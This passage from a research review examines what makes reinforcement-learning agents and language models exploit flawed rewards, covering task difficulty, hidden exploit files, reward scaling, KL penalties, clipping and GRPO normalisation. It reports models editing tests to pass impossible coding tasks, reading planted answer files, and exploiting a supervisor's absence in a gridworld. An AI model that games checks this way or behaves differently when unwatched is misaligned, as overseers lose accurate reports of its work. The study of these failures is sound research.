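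*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) links exploitation to tasks at the edge of what models can solve. It tested eight coding models on twenty tasks, with three runs of each model on each task. More models tended to attempt exploits on tasks where the reward varied more, and the two tasks with no attempts were among those where it varied least. The paper uses this variation as a measure of difficulty, but variation does not always rise with difficulty. If a task is pass-or-fail and models pass it with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half the runs pass and zero when all pass or all fail. An exploit that works only occasionally would also make the reward vary more, so exploitation may partly cause the pattern.

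Difficulty seems to matter during training as well. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, 60 percent of unmonitored runs came to exploit the reward when the model could initially solve about half the problems, compared with 100 percent when it could solve only a fifth.

### Tasks with no honest solution

A task is hardest to complete honestly when it is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written description. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. The prompt told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a faulty test. A model could therefore pass only by violating the instructions, so the share of tasks it passed is its exploit rate.

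OpenAI's GPT-5 exploited the tests in 76 percent of 349 repairs to real software projects with many files, but in only 2.9 percent of 103 self-contained programming problems. One test value in each task was altered so that honest work could not succeed, so the chance of honest success can't explain the difference.

The tools probably explain part of the difference. On the repairs, the model could run commands and edit files, including the tests, while on the self-contained problems it could only submit code and read the results. When Zhong and colleagues gave the models a full set of tools for the self-contained problems too, most exploited more often, though o3 did not.

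Among the repairs, the models exploited more often when the original, unaltered task was easy. Every altered task is impossible, so its original difficulty can no longer affect the reward for honest work, and the result need not contradict the idea that difficulty encourages exploitation. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the original difficulty matters because it affects how much code an agent has to understand before it can cheat. The measure also counts only successful exploits, so an agent that tried to cheat on a complicated repair and failed would look honest. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of making exploits harder than about the effect of making honest work harder.

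GPT-5 and o3 exploited much less when they had an acceptable way to give up. The models normally had to keep going for a fixed number of turns, but in a variant of the experiment they could end the task by asking for human help. On repairs with two contradictory tests, this option lowered the exploit rate from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5's rate on the self-contained problems with contradictory tests also depended on the prompt's wording. It was 92 percent with instructions to pass all the tests and 1 percent with instructions to stop at a faulty test.

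Repeated failure may also increase models' tendency to exploit. When models could submit several times and received feedback on the failed tests, their average exploit rate on the contradictory repairs rose from 33 to 38 percent. The increase is small, and some of it could come from models having more attempts at making the same exploit work.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) tracks a pattern of activity inside models that is associated with a task going badly, and finds that the pattern grows stronger before an exploit. This happened both on impossible tasks and on solvable programming problems where the model could call a forbidden function that returned the answer. On the solvable problems, the pattern in one Qwen model was stronger at the moment of exploitation than in runs without an exploit. This would help explain why difficulty encourages exploitation, but the comparison includes only five runs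 with an exploit.

The exploitation rate measured on an impossible task depends on what counts as an exploit. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and language-model judges classified 57.1 percent of the final submissions as exploits. The rate was 82.5 percent on a task where the same entities appeared in the training and test data, but only 16.3 percent on an impossible task, whose data contained no pattern to learn. Agents often read the test answers in the impossible task too, but the judges did not count this as exploitation if the submitted model did not use the answers and did no better than chance on separate data.

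### Larger environments and more capable agents

Early evidence on size mostly concerned the size of the agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards in the Atari game Riverraid and in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less of the intended reward. The intended reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of these it fell suddenly at a certain network size.

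One of these sudden changes occurred where cars from a side road merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their car on the side road and never merge. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway. If merging slows them from 30 to 28 metres per second and the merging car travels at 20, the average speed is

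$$\frac{20 \times 28 + 20}{21} = 27.6$$

If the car stays still, the average speed is $20 \times 30 / 21 = 28.6$ metres per second. The proxy rises by 1 metre per second even though one passenger never arrives.

Because the small networks learned to merge, a designer who tested only those would have had little warning of this.

Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely the agents could act and observe. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the intended reward fell. In the epidemic simulation, where the agent set the level of social distancing, more testing gave it better information about infections, but the proxy reward again stayed about the same and the intended reward fell slightly. An agent with finer control or better information can still do everything it could do before, so its best possible proxy return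 can't fall. But it can also follow new policies, and the designer may like some of them less.

Greater ability did not always hurt performance on the intended objective. In Riverraid, the intended objective was the game's score, but one proxy rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised the score. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start, where nothing could destroy it.

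At least one of the five failures is also debatable, because many patients would consider the result an improvement. The insulin agent learned to reduce a patient's health risk, while Pan and colleagues took the cost of treatment as the intended objective. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of environment size more directly in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated thousands of small environments, including gridworlds, trees and problems with random transitions. They gave each one a random intended reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts, then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the intended return rose at first and later fell.

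Such a reversal can happen when an agent reaches a limit on one activity but can still do more of another. Suppose an agent does amounts $x$ and $y$ of two activities, the proxy reward is $x + y$, and the intended reward is $2x - y$. Both activities add equally to the proxy, so training increases them together. By the time $x$ and $y$ both equal 1, the intended reward has risen from 0 to 1. If $x$ can't go above 1, training can then increase only $y$. When $y$ reaches 3, the proxy has risen from 2 to 4 and the intended reward has fallen to −1. Similar limits exist in every finite environment, because an agent that spends more time in one state has less time for the others.

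Karwowski and colleagues varied one property at a time in environments with random transitions to separate the properties' effects. The table gives the correlation between each property and the size of the drop in intended return.

| Property | Correlation with the fall |
|---|---|
| Number of states | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Discount factor | 0.07 |
| Sparsity factor | −0.09 |
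| Difference between proxy and intended reward | 0.29 |

The number of states made no detectable difference, even when the test was repeated with larger environments. The number of actions, the discount factor and sparsity each explained less than 1 percent of the variation, while the difference between the two rewards explained about 8 percent. The discount factor's effect, though small, still fits the idea that short-sighted agents exploit less. On the fitted line, the average fall grows from 0.3 percent of the range of possible returns at a discount factor of 0 to 1.0 percent at a discount factor of 1.

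The paper leaves it unclear whether sparser or denser rewards led to smaller falls. It defines the sparsity factor as the share of reward values that become zero, which would mean that sparser rewards led to smaller falls. But it also gives 1 as the factor's normal setting, which by that definition would make every reward zero. If the factor is instead the share of values that remain, denser rewards led to smaller falls.

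Karwowski and colleagues computed the policies from complete knowledge of each environment, so no exploit was hard to find. They also used random rewards, whereas the flaws in a real reward often come from situations the designer did not think of, and a larger environment probably has more of those. The study is good evidence that adding states does not by itself make a proxy more dangerous to optimise, but it provides little evidence about agents that have to explore.

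Larger tasks are not always harder. In *BAITBENCH*, the exploit rate fell as the datasets grew, possibly because an honest model learns better from more examples. Comparisons between existing environments are also hard to interpret. For example, the Atari games and simulated robots in Shihab and colleagues' study differ in their rewards as well as their size.

### Hidden exploits and extra openings

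A larger environment can make exploits easier or harder to find, depending on how many exploits it adds and how widely the agent searches. Suppose a folder has ten files, one of which contains the answer, and an agent opens five at random. It has a 50 percent chance of finding the answer. If the folder has 100 files and still only one answer, the chance falls to 5 percent. If ten of the 100 files contain the answer, the chance is 42 percent. If only one does, but the agent opens 50 files because the task is larger, the chance is 50 percent again.

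Roth and colleagues tested how hiding an exploit affects its use. They put the solution to a Wordle game in a file and made the file harder to reach over six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next, the file was in the starting folder among some decoys, so the model had to list the folder's contents. At later levels, the file was deeper in a more crowded file system, and at the last it was also encrypted. Exploitation fell steadily as the file became harder to reach, with 30 trajectories per model at each level.

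Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, opened the file in every trajectory at the easiest level, where the prompt named its location, and never at the other levels. Listing a folder takes one command, so the effort is unlikely to have deterred them. They may have looked only where the prompt directed them, or taken the mention of the file as permission to use it. If so, the easiest level measured how they interpreted the instructions rather than how willing they were to cheat.

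During training, an agent has much longer to find an exploit. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), models could earn the reward by using a hint to the answer, which was either direct or required one, two or three steps of reasoning. With direct hints, the models earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. Hints that required more reasoning took longer to exploit, but the reward eventually approached its maximum in every case. If training continues for long enough, making an exploit harder may therefore only delay it.

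Removing exploits has a more lasting effect than hiding them, provided that no others take their place. Thaman tested four defences, including removing unnecessary files and moving the grading out of the agent's reach. Removing the files alone lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 4.1 percent, and all four defences together lowered it to 0.8 percent. The models still completed 82.8 percent of tasks, compared with 83.2 percent before. The exploit rate can therefore change a great deal with how many exploits there are and how easy they are to reach, even when the honest task stays about equally difficult. However, Thaman did not train any models in the defended environment, where they might have learned to find other exploits.

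### Very simple environments

Exploitation can occur even in simple environments. In the eight-cell boat race, the language models that Çağatan and Zhao trained found the back-and-forth loop immediately and never tried a full lap. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did not prevent this.

They also trained models in the gridworld where an agent loses 30 points for stepping on a certain cell of the short route, but only if a supervisor is present. The hidden measure subtracts these points whether or not the supervisor is there. In two of three runs, a 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the proxy and 10 on the hidden measure. A 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. If the supervisor is present in half the episodes, an agent that always takes the short route loses 15 points on average, so it can't score more than 35 on the proxy. The smaller model's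 scores fit an agent that ignores the supervisor. The larger model scored above 35, so it must usually have avoided the cell under supervision, and the 15-point gap between its two scores suggests that it crossed the cell when nobody was watching. Its training had not fully converged, but the scores suggest that it was better than the smaller model at exploiting the supervisor's absence.

Çağatan and Zhao also tried a prompt that encouraged the model to explore and question the obvious move. The prompt delayed the exploit in the supervisor gridworld but did not prevent it. A bonus for more random behaviour had no useful effect, and a larger bonus made the models produce nonsense.

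In the tests of finished models, some of the poor scores came from uncertainty about the task, because the prompts did not mention its purpose. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its average on the hidden measure rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without that instruction.

Leike and colleagues kept the original gridworlds simple so that few other factors could affect the results. They suggested using the gridworlds as a minimal safety check, since an algorithm that misbehaves in them is unlikely to behave safely in a larger environment. An algorithm that passes may still fail elsewhere, for example if a larger environment has exploits that the gridworlds lack.

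### Does the simpler route win?

To explain the results on difficulty, Thaman proposes that agents exploit when the exploit is simpler than the honest solution, given how they search. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* makes a similar proposal about training. The two experiments by Roth and colleagues fit this explanation, because exploitation rose when the game became harder and fell when the answer became harder to find.

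"Simpler" could mean that a route takes less effort or that it is more likely to succeed. In Wordle, reducing the number of guesses shortens the honest game but makes winning less likely. The models exploited more when they had fewer guesses, so the chance of success seems to have mattered more there than the amount of work. In the Tower of Hanoi, extra disks increase both the work and the risk of failure, so the results can't separate the two effects.

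The explanation is wrong as a strict rule. Many of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark require less work than the honest solution, but even the model that exploited most did so in only 13.9 percent of standard evaluations. Models also differ in ways that difficulty doesn't explain, so a model that finds a task harder won't necessarily exploit more. Across the full set of games that Roth and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58 percent of the games it played honestly and Gemma 4 31B won 40 percent, the highest and lowest shares of the 12 models. Yet their exploit rates were almost the same, at 9.5 and 9.0 percent of trajectories. The explanation works better as the claim that a given model will exploit more often as the exploit becomes easier relative to the honest task.

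It would count against this weaker claim if a model that sometimes exploits did not do so more often when the honest task became harder and the exploits stayed the same. It would also count against the claim if agents regularly chose exploits that took more effort than the honest solution and succeeded no more often. If the claim is right, exploitation should change little when both routes become harder to the same degree. Farquhar and colleagues found roughly this when they enlarged their Camera Dropbox gridworld, though the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon for both behaviours.

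Any such test has to measure the difficulty of each route separately. Researchers could measure how hard the task is to solve honestly by removing the exploits, and how hard it is to exploit by telling the model to use one. If they instead infer difficulty from the agent's choice, the explanation can't be falsified, because whichever route the agent took will count as the easier one.

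## Does the size of the reward matter?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, so it cannot by itself make an exploit the better choice. Size matters when a designer adds to rewards, caps them, or weighs them against something that does not grow with them, such as a penalty for moving away from a starting policy.

Reward size can also affect learning. In many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, the updates grow in proportion to the returns, so a step size that suits one task can be wrong for another, as *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that doubling the values a network must predict quadruples the updates to all its layers except the last. Very large updates can ruin learning. This would change the exploit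 rate, but there is no general reason for it to hinder honest behaviour more than exploits.

### Adding a constant to every step

Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes all returns equally if all episodes have the same length, but not if the agent can end or prolong an episode.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 10 for finishing a task, which takes at least 10 steps. The episode ends when the agent finishes the task or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. The agent can also leave at the first step and earn nothing. Rewards are not discounted. The designer then adds a constant $c$ to the reward at every step.

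| Plan | Return |
|---|---|
| Finish as soon as possible | $10 + 10c$ |
| Finish at the last possible step | $10 + 100c$ |
| Leave at the first step | $c$ |

The best plan is to wait until the last moment if the constant is positive, and to leave immediately if it is below about −1.1. Finishing promptly is the single best plan only when the constant is between about −1.1 and 0. The language models that walked into the water in the island gridworld likewise stopped a penalty of 1 per step by doing so.

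*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test environments, isolates the effect with three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. It should keep moving if each step gives a reward of +1 and end the episode if each step gives −1.

A constant reward can even produce behavior that looks skilled, although the only information it gives about the task comes from when the episode ends. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), a constant positive reward was enough to train a simulated one-legged hopper, because falling ended the episode, but not a two-legged walker. A constant negative reward was enough to train a robot arm to lift an object, because lifting it ended the episode and therefore the penalties, but not to do a harder assembly task.

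Designers of walking robots often add a constant survival bonus to the reward for each time step without a fall. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for humanoid movement, still uses one. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a simulated walker, which did best with a bonus of 1. Without a bonus it tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it stood still and collected the reward for not falling.

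A larger bonus can discourage walking because walking is riskier than standing, and a walker that falls stops collecting the bonus. Suppose walking earns 2 per step on top of the bonus and carries a 0.1 percent risk of falling at each step, in an episode of at most 1,000 steps. A walker then stays up for about 632 steps on average. With a bonus of 1 per step, walking earns about 1,900 and standing earns 1,000. With a bonus of 5, walking earns about 4,400 and standing earns 5,000. The experiment covered one environment and one algorithm, but it is a rare case in which researchers changed only the size of a reward and an exploit appeared.

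### Rewards against a penalty for change

Language-model training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes its own answers than the old one did. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

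where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ has to be the same for every answer. This gives the formula that Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, use as their point of comparison:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Only the ratio $r/\beta$ appears, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

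Suppose the starting policy produces an exploit with probability 0.001, and the exploit earns 1 more reward than any other answer. At $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises its probability to about 13 percent. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises the probability to about 96 percent. Doubling the rewards while keeping $\beta$ at 0.2 would also raise it to about 96 percent.

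An exploit's initial rarity gives limited protection, because its odds grow exponentially with its extra reward. An exploit that starts at a probability of one in a thousand reaches 50 percent when its extra reward is 6.9 times $\beta$. One that starts at one in a million needs 13.8 times $\beta$, only twice as much. But the formula describes the end of training, and a real run may stop long before it finds such a rare exploit.

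Some designers drop the penalty altogether. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* sets $\beta$ to zero on the grounds that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. This is true of a checker that only compares numbers, but not of a test file that the model can edit. With $\beta$ at zero, the overall reward scale no longer affects which policy is best, but there is also no penalty to discourage the exploit.

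### Clipping

Rewards in Atari video games vary widely in size. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. The deep Q-network (DQN), an early agent that learned many of these games with the same settings, replaced any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1. This kept the updates manageable but changed the task, because the agent then maximised how often it earned rewards instead of their sum.

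In the earlier example, the agent could loop for a reward of 1 every 10 steps or finish for a reward of 20. At a discount factor of 0.99, finishing was worth 12.1 and looping 9.5. Clipping reduces the reward for finishing to 1, so finishing is worth only 0.61, while looping is still worth 9.5. Looping is then the better choice at every discount factor above zero. If a designer had chosen the reward of 20 to prevent looping, clipping the rewards to stabilise training would remove that protection.

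In experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, an agent trained on clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than small pellets in Ms. Pac-Man, while an agent trained on the true rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. But clipping sometimes helped. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run than the unclipped agent, which quickly shot a mothership to reach the next level. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the unclipped agent was too short-sighted, because its discount factor of 0.99 covered only the next dozen or so seconds of play.

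*Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that clipping worked well on Atari overall because collecting many rewards of any size happens to suit the way many of the games are designed. A designer cannot count on this in other environments. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later Atari agents mostly compressed their estimates of future reward instead of clipping the rewards. Compression reduces the gap between large and small values without making them equal.

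### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art as a replacement for clipping. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values $Y$ that the network has to predict, and trains the network on $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$. To recover the prediction on the original scale, it multiplies the network's output by $\sigma$ and adds $\mu$.

The difficulty is that whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, every prediction would change with them, including those that were already right. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer at the same moment. If that layer has weights $w$ and an offset $b$, the new ones are

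$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

Suppose the network predicts 5 with $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and no offset. A run of large rewards then moves the mean to 10 and the standard deviation to 20. The weighted part of the output shrinks from 5 to 0.25 and the offset becomes −0.5. The real prediction is still $20 \times (0.25 - 0.5) + 10 = 5$.

The typical size of the updates varied across 57 games by more than six orders of magnitude with neither clipping nor Pop-Art, by almost four with clipping, and by less than two with Pop-Art. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the games.

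Pop-Art preserves the ratio between rewards, so a ghost worth 1,600 still counts 64 times as much as a pellet worth 25. For the same reason, it does not correct a faulty reward. If an agent in a boat race scores more by circling in a lagoon than by finishing, it still does after normalisation.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes scale by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten then has no effect, even with a penalty for leaving the starting policy. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves that the standardised reward replaces $r$ in the exponential formula when groups are very large and the usual limit on each update is removed.

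This removes one danger but creates another, because a small reward advantage can now produce a strong incentive. Vojnovic and Yun analysed questions with two possible answers and found that, in very large groups, the size of the reward difference does not affect how strongly training favours the higher-reward answer. For the exploit with a starting probability of 0.001 and $\beta = 0.2$, their version of the GRPO objective leads to a final probability of about 96 percent, whether the exploit's reward is 1 or 0.01 higher than the honest answer's. Under the ordinary penalty, an extra reward of 1 raised the probability to 13 percent, and an extra 0.01 would barely have changed it from 0.001.

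Real groups are small, so most of them don't contain a rare exploit. Honest attempts also usually differ in reward, and the effect of the exploit's extra reward then depends on how large it is relative to that spread. An extra 0.01 has little effect if honest rewards vary by 0.3, but it can dominate training on a problem where every honest attempt earns zero.

*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide, repeats the objection in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation favours very easy and very hard questions. It gives the example of eight attempts that split 7 to 1, where the effect is modest. The standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split, so the division scales up the advantages 1.5 times as much as it would for an even split. With one success in 64 attempts, the factor is about 4.

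Bay and Yearick describe this effect as a change in the objective. With large groups, GRPO effectively maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than the success rate $p$. Raising the success rate from 1 to 2 percent then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. An exploit that works on problems the model otherwise can't solve gets this extra weight.

But leaving out the division makes the overall scale of the rewards matter again. If a designer multiplies the rewards by ten, the advantages also grow tenfold, and the penalty for leaving the starting policy becomes relatively weaker. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that GRPO misjudges advantages with or without the division, because the algorithm learns nothing from groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, any group of eight attempts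 it learns from must include at least one success, a rate of at least 12.5 percent, so GRPO treats a success as less exceptional than it is.

### One reward against another

Normalising the total reward does not change the balance between its components. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, when the components are uncorrelated, each component's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For example, if two uncorrelated components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of 5.1. The components' correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so training follows the second component almost exclusively.

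Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In the training curves they show, the readability reward varied more between attempts than the accuracy reward. Llama 3.2 3B raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It did this by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped using Japanese characters at all. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6 percent of the time.

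When the researchers normalised each reward separately, the judge preferred the trained model 68.8 percent of the time, with scores of 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability. This was in effect a test of relative reward size, because the two rewards measured the same things as before and only their influence changed.

The pattern was less clear with other models. Sarashina also gained readability and lost accuracy under ordinary GRPO, but the judge preferred its output to the original 66 percent of the time, so the trade may have been reasonable.

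### Varying the size of a bonus

Few experiments change the size of a reward during training and measure exploitation directly. The most useful recent one comes from Wang and colleagues, who added bonuses for irrelevant features to a judge's score. In two of their settings, they compared bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, added to a quality score between 0 and 1. One bonus rewarded certain words in medical answers, and the other a rigid format in an instruction-following task. In the table, prevalence is the share of high-scoring answers that use the exploit.

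| Exploit | Bonus | Reported onset (step) | Prevalence reaches 20% (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 0.3 | 133 | 139 |
| Certain words | 0.5 | 91 | 93 |
| Certain words | 1.0 | 70 | 80 |
| Rigid format | 0.3 | 316 | 171 |
| Rigid format | 0.5 | 301 | 171 |
| Rigid format | 1.0 | 262 | 169 |

The reported onset comes earlier with a larger bonus in both settings, but the way onset is measured favours this result. Onset requires the average gap between the judge's scores with and without the bonus to pass a threshold, and that gap equals the bonus multiplied by how often the model earns it. If the threshold stays the same, a larger bonus reaches it at a lower exploit rate. Prevalence avoids this problem, and by that measure the size of the bonus made no difference to the rigid format.

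A larger bonus does seem to make the model exploit the rewarded words sooner. Prevalence took 59 fewer steps to reach 20 percent with the largest bonus than with the smallest. A larger bonus also pushes more exploiting answers into the high-scoring group, which would raise prevalence even if the model behaved the same. That could explain only part of the 59-step difference, though, because prevalence climbed from 20 to 60 percent within 30 steps at every bonus size.

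Most of the gain came between bonuses of 0.3 and 0.5, as would be expected from dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if the quality scores in a group of 16 have a standard deviation of 0.2 and one answer of average quality earns the bonus, its advantage is about 1.3 with a bonus of 0.3, 2.0 with 0.5 and 3.0 with 1.0. The advantage cannot exceed 3.87, however large the bonus.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the bonus has almost no effect on how fast an exploit spreads once it has appeared. The results for the rigid format support this, since its prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent with every bonus. They attribute this slow spread to the model's limited ability, because it produced the format only 66 percent of the time even when a prompt asked for it. The results for the rewarded words fit the conclusion less well, since their prevalence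 took 29 steps to rise from 20 to 60 percent with the smallest bonus, but 18 and 20 steps with the larger ones. Because the experiment covered only two exploits and one model, it suggests little more than that larger bonuses can speed up the discovery of an easy exploit.

### Very large rewards

Learned reward models usually give scores without a fixed upper limit, and the highest scores are often the least trustworthy. The classic study of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained policies on imperfect copies of it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

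$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and is back at its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times larger, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. The 2024 work found that the curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Since larger rewards overcome more of the penalty for moving away, raising the scale with a fixed $\beta$ can carry a policy past the peak.

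In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the KL penalty can fail completely. They model the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. Whether the penalty fails depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

With heavy tails, a policy can obtain an average reward as high as you like while staying as close as you like to the starting policy. It behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally gives an answer whose reward is far too high. For example, raising the probability of a reward above some threshold $t$ to $10/t$ adds at least 10 to the average reward. The table shows the resulting KL divergence when the original probability of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is $e^{-t}$, which is not.

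| Threshold | New probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

Under the heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the policy moves to rarer and more extreme errors, whereas under the light tail it stays near 10. The heavy tail therefore lets the average reward grow without limit while the true value of the answers stays at the starting policy's level. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit.

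This danger comes from the most extreme errors and not from the overall scale, because multiplying all rewards by a constant does not make a light tail heavy. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. For one of them, they also searched for text with an unusually high reward. A policy that produced the highest-reward text they found 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They warn that real errors are probably not independent of true value. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

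Bounding the reward for each answer rules this failure out. Kwa and colleagues note that applying a bounded function to the average reward instead does not help, because once the average is high enough, the policy gains most by moving back towards its starting point and relying on rare, extreme errors in the reward.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested bounded rewards in practice. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with proximal policy optimisation on the scores of a learned reward model. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with those Gemma2-2B gave before this training, correcting for length. A win rate of 50 percent for the trained model means no change.

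| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Rescale to between 0 and 1 using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer's score | 70.8% |

Without any treatment, the reward kept rising while the answers became useless. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, the model produced a meaningless string of technical words.

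The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, rises steeply around zero and then levels off at 1. If an honest answer scores 4 above the reference and an exploit scores 8 above it, the sigmoid turns these scores into 0.982 and 0.9997, shrinking the difference from 4 to less than 0.02. At $\beta = 0.1$, the raw difference would multiply the odds of the exploit relative to the honest answer by $e^{40}$, and the bounded difference would multiply them by about 1.2. The drawback is that an excellent answer also gets hardly more reward than a good one.

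Being bounded does not fully explain the results. The clipping limits could rise with the rewards because they moved with the running mean, but the limits in the rescaling method moved too, and that method worked. Both successful methods in the table also made the rewards small compared with the KL penalty. In separate runs, Fu and colleagues raised the win rate by increasing $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, and lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. None of the treatments only divided the rewards by a constant, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of shape and size. Shape probably matters as well, because in a second pass through the training data the win rate fell with the rescaling method but held up with the sigmoid.

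The sigmoid's benefit also depended on the algorithm and the model. Proximal policy optimisation trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards destabilise it. The sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama 3.1 8B under GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent without the sigmoid and ended at about 62 percent with it. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no lasting exploitation under either algorithm, and under GRPO its win rate was slightly higher without the sigmoid (84 percent) than with it (81 percent).

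Bounding the reward does not help when it is already either 0 or 1, as in most coding tasks, because an exploit can earn the same reward as a correct solution whatever the upper bound.

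## What would an experiment need to show to settle these questions?

Few experiments so far have changed one property of the reward or the task during training, kept everything else the same, and repeated the training often enough to rule out chance. This is easy to do in a small artificial environment, because experimenters can calculate the reward for every behaviour in advance. They would then need to reproduce the main results in language models, where they can't calculate this.

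### What else changes along with the factor

A confound is something that changes along with the factor being tested and could explain the result by itself. For example, adding rewards to a sparse task often changes which policy earns the most. If agents then exploit more, the cause may be that change rather than the frequency of reward. Before training, an experimenter can calculate what the best honest policy and the best exploiting policy earn in each condition. If the difference between the two varies across conditions, adjusting the final rewards can make it the same again.

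Longer tasks are usually harder, and their results are harder to check. In the chains that Thaman tested, exploitation jumped at the first step the agent could not verify, and in *SpecBench* the larger programs had fewer tests per line of code. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter could add steps that take no skill, place the unverifiable step at every position in the chain, and keep the number of tests per line of code constant.

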